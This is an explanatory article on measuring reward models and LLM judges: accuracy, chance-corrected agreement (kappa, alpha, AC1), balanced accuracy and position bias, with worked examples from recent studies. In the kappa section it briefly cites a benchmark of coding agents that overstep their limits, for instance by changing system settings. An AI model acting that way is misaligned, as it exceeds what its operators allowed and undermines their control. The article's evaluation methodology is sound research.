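# Why accuracy alone does not certify a reward model or an LLM judge

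## Reward models, LLM judges and what their accuracy measures

A reward model scores answers written by a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade one answer or choose the better of two. Both exist because open-ended answers are hard to grade. A program can check a sum, but no simple rule decides which of two travel blog posts is better, and asking people is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave LLM judging its name and proposed it as a cheap substitute for human raters.

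The scores have several uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model under training (the policy) writes answers, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the reward model or judge keeps the one it scores highest, without changing the policy. Judges also decide benchmark results. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, describes researchers declaring a method better because a judge gave it 7.4 rather than 7.2. Companies also run judges over the output of live products, and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report hundreds of documented deployments.

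Before relying on such a model, developers usually compare its verdicts with reference verdicts, called gold labels, and report the share that match as its accuracy.

### Scores and written verdicts

The classic reward model is scalar: it reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard recipe, which uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 to turn two scores into a probability:

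P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = exp *r(x, y*₁*)* / [exp *r(x, y*₁*)* + exp *r(x, y*₂*)*]

Training raises the probability of the recorded choices by minimising the average of log(1 + exp(*r*_rejected − *r*_chosen)). Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 0.73 probability of being chosen, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, a reward is informative only when compared with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

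*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative reward model as producing a reasoning passage (a rubric, a check of the solution or a critique) and then a verdict. Accuracy compares only the verdict with the gold label. The usual training signal for these models has the same limit. Su and colleagues point out that a careful critique and a careless one earn equal reward whenever they reach the same verdict. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) classes LLM judges as a form of generative reward model. The main difference is that a judge may be a general-purpose model that has been prompted for the task but not trained for it.

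That preparation can matter a lot. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) ran a scalar reward model and a prompted chat model, each with about eight billion parameters, on the same test items. The reward model scored 97.6% on the RewardBench test set and 76.4% on JudgeBench, while the chat model scored 77.8% and 61.1%. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because Nandakishore picked the reward model for leading a leaderboard for its size and gave the chat model at most 64 tokens and no room to reason. Large judges do far better than that chat model. Norman and colleagues measured 95.6% on RewardBench and 96.4% on JudgeBench for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

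Judges also differ in how many answers they see at once. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, while a pairwise judge reads two and picks one, or declares a tie where the prompt allows it. For each question, ranking 20 systems takes 20 pointwise scores or 190 pairwise comparisons. But Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores may miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Anand measured both methods and found that judges giving pointwise scores from 0 to 5 disagreed about which systems were better, and that adding questions could not remove this disagreement. Pairwise judging nearly eliminated it, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

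### Accuracy on answer pairs

A pairwise test item holds a prompt, two answers and a gold label *y*ᵢ. If *v*ᵢ is the verdict on item *i*, then over *n* items

accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*v*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Scalar reward models never issue a verdict, so Ai2's *RewardBench*, a test set that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, counts a win when the chosen answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a model gives these rewards to four pairs, chosen answer first: 3.1 and 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, 2.5 and 2.6, 4.0 and −1.0. It wins three of four, an accuracy of 75%. A lead of 0.1 earns as much as a lead of 5. The sizes of the gaps drop out of the figure, although training depends on how widely the rewards spread (the reward variance).

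The figure also depends on where the gold labels come from, and three widely used test sets get them in different ways.

MT-Bench gets its preference labels from people. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight labelers, mostly graduate students, compared the answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, judging pairwise, agreed with the labelers 85% of the time, while the labelers agreed with one another 81% of the time. Those percentages exclude ties, and the study recorded a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement was 66% and the labelers' 63%, but guessing would then give 33% instead of 50%. Agreement also rose from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for models far apart, so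 a test set full of lopsided pairs raises any judge's measured agreement.

JudgeBench tests whether a judge picks the correct response, rather than the one people prefer. Tan and colleagues reasoned that crowd workers cannot reliably mark a hard proof or program, so they started from difficult exam, puzzle, maths and coding questions with checkable answers. They sampled several responses to each question from one model, GPT-4o, kept only the questions it answered correctly some of the time, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Because one model wrote both, their style gives a judge few clues about which is correct. A second model rechecked the marking, and the team dropped responses that had failed the automatic check over formatting alone. This left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. The judge sees each pair in both orders,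 and contradictory verdicts count as an error. One drawback is that the questions are hard for GPT-4o in particular. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists a further 270 pairs, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as part of the benchmark.

Each example in *RewardBench* has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the examples cover chat, reasoning and safety. The benchmark includes comparisons where the reason for the preference is subtle but checkable, such as a bug or a false fact. Norman and colleagues, who used 2,981 of its pairs, noticed that the correct answer always came first. The order doesn't affect a scalar model that scores answers separately. But a generative judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score, so they randomised the positions.

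Even sound labels reflect a particular standard for what makes an answer better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 50,013 answer pairs from 17 sources. People labelled nine of the sources, AI models labelled two, and the labels for the other six came from a benchmark's own criteria. Longer answers tended to win in one source and lose in another. The team had 21 judges compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and factual accuracy, and then fitted only the attribute weights to each source's labels. Average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. Some of the errors that lower a judge's accuracy are therefore differences in priorities. A judge can see the same qualities in two answers as the labellers did and still be marked wrong because it weighs those qualities differently.

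### The benchmarks in use in 2026

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) calls RewardBench the most widely used test of reward models and close to saturation, which fits Nandakishore's 97.6%. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unseen questions from real users. The prompts cover six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (whether an answer stays on topic) and ties. In every domain except ties, each item has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Ties questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several correct answers. For full credit, a model must rank all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any of them. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

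Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The top reward model in the paper by Malik and colleagues averaged 84.1, scoring 98.4 on focus but 66.3 on precise instruction following. *Skill-RM*, a system that gives a judge a library of grading procedures and tools, reached 85.0 in June 2026, or 86.0 with extra material for individual items.

Some of the drop comes from the scoring method. Nandakishore scored one reward model in two ways on the same RewardBench 2 answers, leaving out the ties domain. The model got 95.0% when the right answer was compared with each wrong answer separately, and 87.6% when it had to beat all three. If the three comparisons were independent, a model that got each one right 95% of the time would get all three right about 86% of the time (0.95³). Pairwise and best-of-four scores therefore should not be listed in the same column.

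Researchers still use other benchmarks besides RewardBench 2. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) uses the original RewardBench and RM-Bench, which tests whether a model catches small errors and whether it is swayed by polished style. Su and colleagues report results on four benchmarks, and the scores differ too much for any one benchmark to be enough. Over the domains they display, the DeepSeek-based version of their model averages 91.6 on RewardBench, 81.3 on RM-Bench, 74.7 on RewardBench 2 and 73.1 on JudgeBench. There are also specialised benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 has the top score on *LegalRewardBench* (2026), at 86.85. On *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which covers the tool calls of AI agents, judges of every size scored between 77% and 82% on the hard items when they had no reference answer.

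### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose the longer answer is correct in 85 of 100 answer pairs. Judge A picks the correct answer with probability 0.85 on every pair, independently of its other calls. Judge B always picks the longer answer. Both have an expected accuracy of 85%, but Judge A's errors fall randomly across all the pairs, while Judge B is always wrong on the 15 pairs where the shorter answer is correct.

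| | Judge A: scattered errors | Judge B: always the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one call per pair | 85% | 85% |
| Share of pairs on which two calls agree | 74.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the majority over five calls | 97% | 85% |
| Accuracy if the shorter answer is correct in 60 of 100 pairs | 85% | 40% |

Judge A's verdicts on the same item vary from call to call. This is judge variance, and averaging over calls removes most of it. Judge B has a bias, which means its errors go in the same direction each time, so averaging over more calls does not reduce them.

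Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when something irrelevant changes, in this case when the call is repeated. Validity is how well the judge measures the quality it is meant to measure. Judge B is perfectly reliable across calls but has poor validity, because it measures length. It scored 85% because length and correctness happened to be correlated in the test set.

Real judges mix the two kinds of error, but the combination in Judge B does occur. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose self-agreement on repeated items exceeded 0.95 but whose choices leaned towards one position by more than ten percentage points.

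Accuracy puts some limit on unreliability. When two calls disagree about a pair, exactly one of them matches the gold label, so if they disagree on a share *f* of the pairs, their average accuracy is at most 1 − *f*/2. An average of 85% is therefore compatible with any *f* from zero to 30%. This bound holds only when the average includes both calls. If a test uses one fixed order of answers, its accuracy does not limit how often the verdict changes when the order is reversed, so a judge could score 85% on the pairs as listed and 15% on the same pairs reversed.

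Most accuracy figures come from tests of that kind. They average over items tested with one response order, one call per item, and usually one language and one mix of tasks, so they don't show what happens when any of these changes. JudgeBench does vary the order, but it reports only a combined accuracy, in which a judge that gives contradictory verdicts on an item loses the same point as one that is wrong in both orders.

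A reward model can also be used differently from how it was tested. A benchmark has it rank answers already collected, whereas in training the policy keeps writing new ones in response to the scores. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models. Among the reward models that suited the policy, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to policies of about the same quality. Some of the top scorers were built from a different starting model than the policy and often failed to improve it.

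## Correcting agreement for chance

A judge that tossed a coin would still match the gold label on half of all answer pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, rescales agreement so that guessing earns nothing:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. The chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is the share on which they would be expected to match if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

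Suppose people prefer answer A in 60 of 100 pairs, and a judge prefers A in 70. Both choose A in 55 pairs and both choose B in 25, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. By chance they would both choose A in 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the pairs and B in 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so *p*ₑ is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57, which means the judge's improvement over chance agreement is 57% of the maximum possible.

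When a test has no ties and the better answer comes first in exactly half the pairs, chance agreement is 50% whatever the judge's habits. Kappa then equals twice the accuracy minus one, so it ranks judges exactly as accuracy does. If a judge with scattered errors and a judge that always picks the longer answer were both 85% accurate on such a test, both would get a kappa of 0.70. Kappa therefore can't reveal a bias such as the second judge's preference for longer answers.

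### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's formula takes exactly two raters, such as one judge and one set of gold labels. Fleiss' kappa takes more, provided every item has the same number of ratings, so it suits a panel of human labelers or repeated calls to one judge. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, gives the calculation. Each item's score is the share of rater pairs that agree. If five calls return four votes for A and one for B, six of the ten pairs agree and the item scores 0.6. The average score over all items is *p*ₒ. Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is the sum of the squared label shares, pooled over all raters. If 60% of all votes are for A and 40% are for B, *p*ₑ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

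Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement, as α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It allows missing ratings and can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. This makes it the usual choice for pointwise scores, or when each labeler has rated only some of the items.

For two raters and unordered labels, alpha is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa, although the two are described as equivalent by James and by Norman and colleagues. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that, for yes-or-no labels, alpha uses the pooled label shares, apart from a small-sample adjustment, whereas Cohen's kappa keeps each rater's shares separate. Alpha is therefore lower when the two raters use the labels at different rates. The difference is usually tiny,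 but it is informative in the largest study of kappa for LLM judges.

### Kappa for 21 judges

Norman and colleagues ran that study in March and April 2026. They tested 21 judges from nine providers. The judges were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and ranged from cheap production models to the frontier models of the time. Every judge used the same pairwise prompt on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons and on the JudgeBench and RewardBench pairs. The 118 runs produced about 541,000 judgments. Of these runs, 63 measured agreement with the gold labels, and the others repeated calls or swapped the answer order to measure consistency and position bias.

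The team set the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next word each time. It also switched off built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it, or capped it at 128 tokens. The results therefore don't show how these judges perform with their reasoning on, which is how many people would use them for a hard proof.

In all 21 judges, and on all three benchmarks, kappa was lower than exact match (the study's term for accuracy). The averages over the 21 judges were:

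| Benchmark | Exact match | Kappa | Gap in points | Gap expected if chance agreement were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 0.44 | 38.6 | 16.9 |
| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 0.55 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| RewardBench | 91.2% | 0.81 | 10.2 | 8.8 |

The last column follows from the formula. When chance agreement is 50%, the gap between accuracy and kappa equals the error rate. The error rate accounts for most of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench, and the gap is larger on JudgeBench mainly because the judges made more mistakes there. On MT-Bench, the error rate accounts for less than half of the gap.

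### Why the gap is so large on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between exact match and kappa on MT-Bench to the benchmark's three labels (A, B and tie). They describe the labels as balanced, put chance agreement at about one third and argue that balance raises it. But chance agreement with two balanced labels is one half, so having three should make the gap smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an exact match of 0.849. With chance agreement of one third, its kappa would be (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77, but the study reports 0.511. If both figures came from the same items, chance agreement would have to be 69%. With two labels, that would require both raters to favor the same label and each use it about 81% of the time.

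Ties are a better explanation. The study's exact match excludes every item that people labeled a tie. Its appendix lists ties among the MT-Bench labels and describes kappa as the standard two-rater formula, with no such exclusion. The two figures therefore seem to cover different items.

Claude Sonnet 4 has an exact match of 0.843. Suppose people called 22% of the items ties, the judge never did, and both otherwise chose A and B equally often. Over all items, observed agreement would fall to 0.78 × 0.843 = 0.66, and chance agreement would be 0.39, giving a kappa of 0.44. Alpha, which calculates chance agreement from pooled label shares, would be 0.42. The reported values are 0.440 for kappa and 0.423 for alpha. Alpha is also below kappa for every judge on MT-Bench, as expected if the judges declare ties less often than people do. On RewardBench, which has no ties, kappa and alpha are the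 same to three decimals.

The 22% is a fitted value, because the paper doesn't give the share of human ties, but it is plausible. In the first-turn votes that Zheng and colleagues collected, a third of the comparisons between two labelers included at least one tie vote, so ties made up between 17% and 34% of those votes. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that MT-Bench has 3,355 human votes on 1,814 distinct comparisons. The items are hard to trace further because Norman and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 2,391.

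Tied gold labels may not fully explain why exact match and kappa rank judges differently. JudgeBench has none, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on exact match (0.964 against 0.956) and lower on kappa (0.841 against 0.875). One possible reason is that exact match also skips items on which the judge declared a tie or gave no usable verdict.

The original MT-Bench results show the same effect in a single judge. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded, which gives a kappa of about 0.70 against a 50% baseline. With ties included, it agreed 66% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.49 against a baseline of one third. Leaving out ties also makes a test easier. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Chatbot Arena, where the public compares anonymous models, concentrate among closely matched models. The items that exact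 match leaves out are therefore often the hardest to judge.

On MT-Bench, kappa largely penalises judges for choosing a winner where people saw none, so it does not show that nearly 40 points of an 83% score are luck. Choosing a winner in such cases matters a good deal if the judge has to report that two systems are equally good, and much less if it only has to pick one of two answers.

### What counts as a good kappa

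Many papers grade kappa on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, where 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary.

Agreement between people is a more useful standard. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) had LLM judges and human annotators check answers against a reference. It compared each judge's average kappa with three annotators to the 0.801 that the annotators reached among themselves. On MT-Bench, human labelers agreed 63% of the time with ties included, which is a kappa of only about 0.45, close to the average of the 21 judges. A kappa of 0.5 would therefore be well below human agreement on the first task but about equal to it on the second.

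### When one label dominates

Kappa can mislead in the other direction when nearly every item has the same label. Suppose a judge checks outputs for safety violations, and both it and the human labelers mark 95% of them as acceptable. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of outputs by chance alone. That leaves only 9.5 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, so each disagreement lowers kappa sharply.

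Suppose the people and the judge each flag five of 100 outputs. The table shows how the usual measures change with the number of outputs that both flag. AC1 and balanced accuracy, the last two rows, are proposed remedies.

| | No shared flags | Two shared flags | Four shared flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
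| Balanced accuracy | 47% | 68% | 89% |

In the middle column the raters agree on 94 of 100 outputs, but kappa is only 0.37. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* points out that it affects every measure of this type, including Fleiss' version. The low kappa is less surprising than the name suggests, because the judge in that column missed three of the five violations. The judge in the first column missed all five and still agreed with people 90% of the time. A low kappa correctly indicates that the agreement is on the easy, common label, but it doesn't distinguish a judge that misses violations from a test set with too few of them.

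In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, for example, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 in two other categories. Based on the label counts and the judges' reasoning, the paper attributes most of the negative scores to how rarely agents changed system settings or ran out of time. That is a fair response to the concern that the judges were guessing at random, but there is still no evidence that the judge can find those violations.

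When every gold label in a test is the same, kappa is zero for every judge, even a perfect one, because chance agreement equals the judge's actual agreement. This was the case in RewardBench before Norman and colleagues randomised the answer order. They had predicted kappas of at most 0.05 on this benchmark, but with the random order the values ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

A low kappa doesn't prove that the labels were skewed, however. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies. One study had 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and the review takes the difference as a sign that one category dominates. But those two numbers imply chance agreement of 51%, close to the 50% that an even split between two labels would produce.

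### Gwet's AC1

Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but replaces the chance term. For two labels, the new term is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pooled share of one label. It can't exceed 0.5 and shrinks as the labels become more skewed. In the example above, it is 0.095, compared with 0.905 for kappa. This makes AC1 useful in practice because it is more stable when labels are skewed. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-4o's relevance labels for search results with human labels. Kappa fell towards zero in groups of queries and documents where almost all labels were the same. AC1 still varied between those groups, so the paper uses it as the main measure.

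But Menzner and Leidner note that AC1 can be positive even when raters label independently from the same skewed distribution and so agree only by chance. Two raters who each marked a random 95% of outputs as acceptable would get an AC1 of about 0.9. The judge in the table that found none of the violations gets 0.89.

A high AC1 can hide poor agreement on a rare label, even in a study that recommends AC1. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials, partly by whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on this question for 84% of the trials. Kappa was 0.042, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1, and AC1 was 0.881. The paper concludes that AC1 is always the safer choice. Yet one evaluator never used the label "community", and the other two used it four and six times. Together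 with the 84% agreement, these counts imply that two evaluators agreed on that label for only one trial. The low kappa therefore describes how well the evaluators agreed on community trials better than the high AC1 does.

The verbal grades for kappa don't apply to AC1 because the two measures have different baselines. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main measure before seeing the results, and reporting raw agreement and the share of each label alongside it.

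### Balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, drop chance correction altogether. They argue that correcting for chance is beside the point when the true label is known, and that a judge's accuracy should count equally on each class:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Each is calculated within its own class, so neither depends on how common violations are. The proposal is for pointwise judging. For pairwise tests, Collot and colleagues consider the labels already balanced and ordinary accuracy suitable.

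In one example, 83 of 1,000 outputs are violations. The first judge catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 acceptable outputs. The second catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. The second judge has higher ordinary accuracy, 90% to 85%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 91.7%. The first judge has higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%, and the judge that flags nothing scores 50%.

The reason to prefer the first judge lies in how people use such judges, which is often to compare violation rates between models. If a model's true rate is *x*, the judge will report

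sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

The difference in this figure between two models equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. J is 0.61 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second, so a true difference of ten points would appear as 6.1 and 4.9 points respectively. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of its judges were worse than any that a developer would consider.

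Balanced accuracy is a poor guide when one kind of error is worse than the other. Only 32% of the first judge's flags are real violations, compared with 41% of the second's, so a team that has to review every flag by hand may prefer the second. The argument from Youden's J also holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, which it won't if it favours answers from its own model family. The argument requires the gold labels to be true as well, so the case for dismissing kappa is weaker when the labels record the opinions of people who often disagree, as on MT-Bench.

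Test sets also contain few examples of rare classes. With five violations in a test set, changing the verdict on one of them moves sensitivity by 20 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 10.

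## Swapping the order of the answers

A pairwise prompt has to list one of the two answers first. Kappa and balanced accuracy use a single verdict per item, so they can't show whether the order affected that verdict. The standard check is to judge each pair twice, once with answer A first and once with answer B first. The tester then converts each verdict from a position to an answer, because "the first one" means A in the first call and B in the second. The judge is consistent on a pair if it picks the same answer both times, and its verdict has flipped if it picks the same position both times.

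### What two calls per pair can measure

When the judge can't declare a tie, every pair falls into one of four groups. The counts below are an invented example.

| Result of the two calls | Share | Pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer both times | *s* | 75 |
| Wrong answer both times | *w* | 5 |
| First position both times | *f* | 14 |
| Second position both times | *g* | 6 |

Order consistency, *c*, is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders (*s* + *w*, here 80%). The order flip rate is the remaining share (*f* + *g*, or 1 − *c*, here 20%). Strict accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge is right in both orders (*s*, here 75%). Position bias is |P(first wins) − 0.5|, where P(first wins) is the share of calls, across both orders, in which the judge picks the answer listed first.

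Let *a* be the accuracy averaged over both orders. The judge is right twice on a share *s* of the pairs and right exactly once on every flipped pair, so *a* = *s* + (1 − *c*)/2. Strict accuracy is therefore

*s* = *a* − (1 − *c*)/2.

In the example, *a* is 0.85 and strict accuracy is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75.

The share of pairs on which the judge is wrong in both orders is *w* = *c* − *s* = (1 + *c*)/2 − *a*. Neither *s* nor *w* can be negative, which gives

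*c* ≥ |2*a* − 1|.

If a judge's accuracy is 0.85, its order consistency can be anywhere from 0.70 to 1, and its strict accuracy anywhere from 0.70 to 0.85. At the lower end, all its errors come from flips. At the upper end, it never flips and is wrong in both orders on 15% of the pairs. So if two judges are equally accurate, the more consistent one makes more errors that swapping the order can't reveal.

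Position bias depends only on the flipped pairs, because on a consistent pair the answer shown first wins one call and loses the other. The answer shown first wins both calls on a share *f* of all pairs and neither on a share *g*, so P(first wins) = *c*/2 + *f*. Since *c* = 1 − *f* − *g*, the position bias, which is the distance of this probability from 1/2, is |*f* − *g*|/2. In the example it is 0.04.

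Flips in opposite directions therefore cancel. If ten of the 20 flipped pairs favoured the first position and ten the second, the position bias would be zero, even though a fifth of the verdicts would depend on the order. The flip rate is at least twice the position bias, because *f* + *g* can't be smaller than |*f* − *g*|.

Some flips happen by chance, because swapping the order also requires a second call. A judge with 85% accuracy and errors scattered at random across calls would flip on 25.5% of pairs. These flips would favor each position equally often, so position bias would be near zero. The flip rate therefore needs a baseline from repeated calls in the same order, whereas position bias measures a systematic preference for one position.

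Strict accuracy has a blind spot of its own. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, had GPT-4.1 choose the better of two answers to questions about images. In one version of their method, the judge revised its own instructions after every four pairs. In a second version, it did so only for pairs on which its verdict had flipped. The results on 1,247 pairs were:

| | Revising on all pairs | Revising on flipped pairs only |
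|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Order consistency | 80.5% | 94.0% |
| Strict accuracy | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Wrong in both orders (from the formula for *w*) | 16% | 29% |

The two versions have equal strict accuracy, but the second is wrong in both orders nearly twice as often. Some of its consistency also comes from keeping the original verdict on the 80% of pairs where the unmodified judge was already consistent.

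### How ties change the measures

If the judge can declare a tie, a win in one order and a tie in the other usually counts as a flip. A flipped pair may then contain no correct verdict, as when the judge declares a tie in one order and picks the wrong answer in the other. The formula for strict accuracy therefore becomes a lower bound, *s* ≥ *a* − (1 − *c*)/2. Consistency must still be at least 2*a* − 1.

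Ties can make a judge look position-biased when it isn't. Suppose a judge declares a tie in 20% of its calls and splits the rest evenly between the two positions. The first answer then wins 40% of all calls, so the formula gives a bias of 0.1 even though the judge favors neither position. The judge might not change its verdict on any pair when the answers are swapped, so the rule that the flip rate is at least twice the bias also fails. Leaving ties out of P(first wins), or counting each as half a win, removes the false bias.

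Forbidding ties would simplify the arithmetic but lose information. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices can't reveal how many comparisons are really ties. If raters who must choose pick A 60% of the time, they might prefer A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. Or they might prefer A in 30% and B in 20%, and see no difference in the other half, where they still pick A 60% of the time. If a judge's forced choice flips when the answers are swapped, the judge could therefore be biased, or the answers could be equally good.

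### Position bias from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured position bias on deliberately difficult pairs of answers. GPT-3.5 wrote both answers to each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench, and even people sometimes could not tell them apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first on 30% of the pairs and whichever came second on 5%. Claude-v1 favoured the first on 75% and the second on none.

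Some of Claude-v1's bias came from the label "Assistant A". When the team renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2% and its bias reversed, favouring the second answer in 28.7% of pairs and the first in 11.2%. A swap test can't separate label bias from position bias if the first answer is always labelled "Assistant A".

In the 2026 study of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found position biases on MT-Bench from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. By the definition above, a bias of 0.192 means that the first position won either 69% or 31% of the calls. The study doesn't report which, because it gives only the size of the bias. It also measured flip rates for 17 of the judges, including these nine:

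| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
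| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen 3 8B but had about a tenth of the position bias, because its flips favoring the first answer mostly canceled out those favoring the second. A developer who checked only position bias would have passed it despite the flips.

A newer or larger model isn't necessarily less biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash had about 60 times the bias of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.4 was more biased than the much older GPT-4o-mini. Norman and colleagues predicted biases below 0.05 for three models with built-in reasoning, but with that reasoning suppressed, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias that low.

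The average flip rate was 17.3% on JudgeBench, whose pairs are harder to tell apart, compared with 9.9% on MT-Bench. The two strongest judges on JudgeBench flipped less often there than on MT-Bench, so the increase probably depends on how hard the pairs are for the particular judge. The gap between judges also widens if a judge must be right in both orders. GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 67.6% on JudgeBench, and if that figure held in both orders, it was right in both on only about 49% of the pairs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation lowers 96.4% to 95.4%.

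However, nine of the 17 judges have an MT-Bench flip rate below twice their position bias, which is impossible without ties. Norman and colleagues allowed ties and measured the two in separate runs, but Qwen 3 8B would have had to declare a tie in both orders on about a fifth of the pairs to produce its figures. A simpler possibility is that the study reported *f* − *g* without halving it, which would also explain why no judge's bias exceeds its flip rate by more than 0.006. Such an error would not change the ranking of judges by bias, but the true biases would be half as large as reported.

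Zhang and colleagues estimated direction as well as strength. In their model, θ is how strongly the judge prefers answer A, and β is the pull of the first position. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

2θ + 2β when A comes first, and 2θ − 2β when B comes first.

Adding the two cancels β, and subtracting them cancels θ. With only one order, a good first answer and a strong pull towards the first position can't be told apart.

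They applied the model to three judges comparing machine-written news summaries, at temperature 0. The estimates of β were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These values mean that when two summaries are equally good and the judge picks one, it picks the second about 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively. All three judges leaned towards the second answer, although the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was compatible with no bias. The judges of 2023 mostly leaned towards the first, so the direction of the bias varies between studies. The method may underestimate the strongest biases, since it returned 1.40 for a simulated judge whose true β was 2.0.

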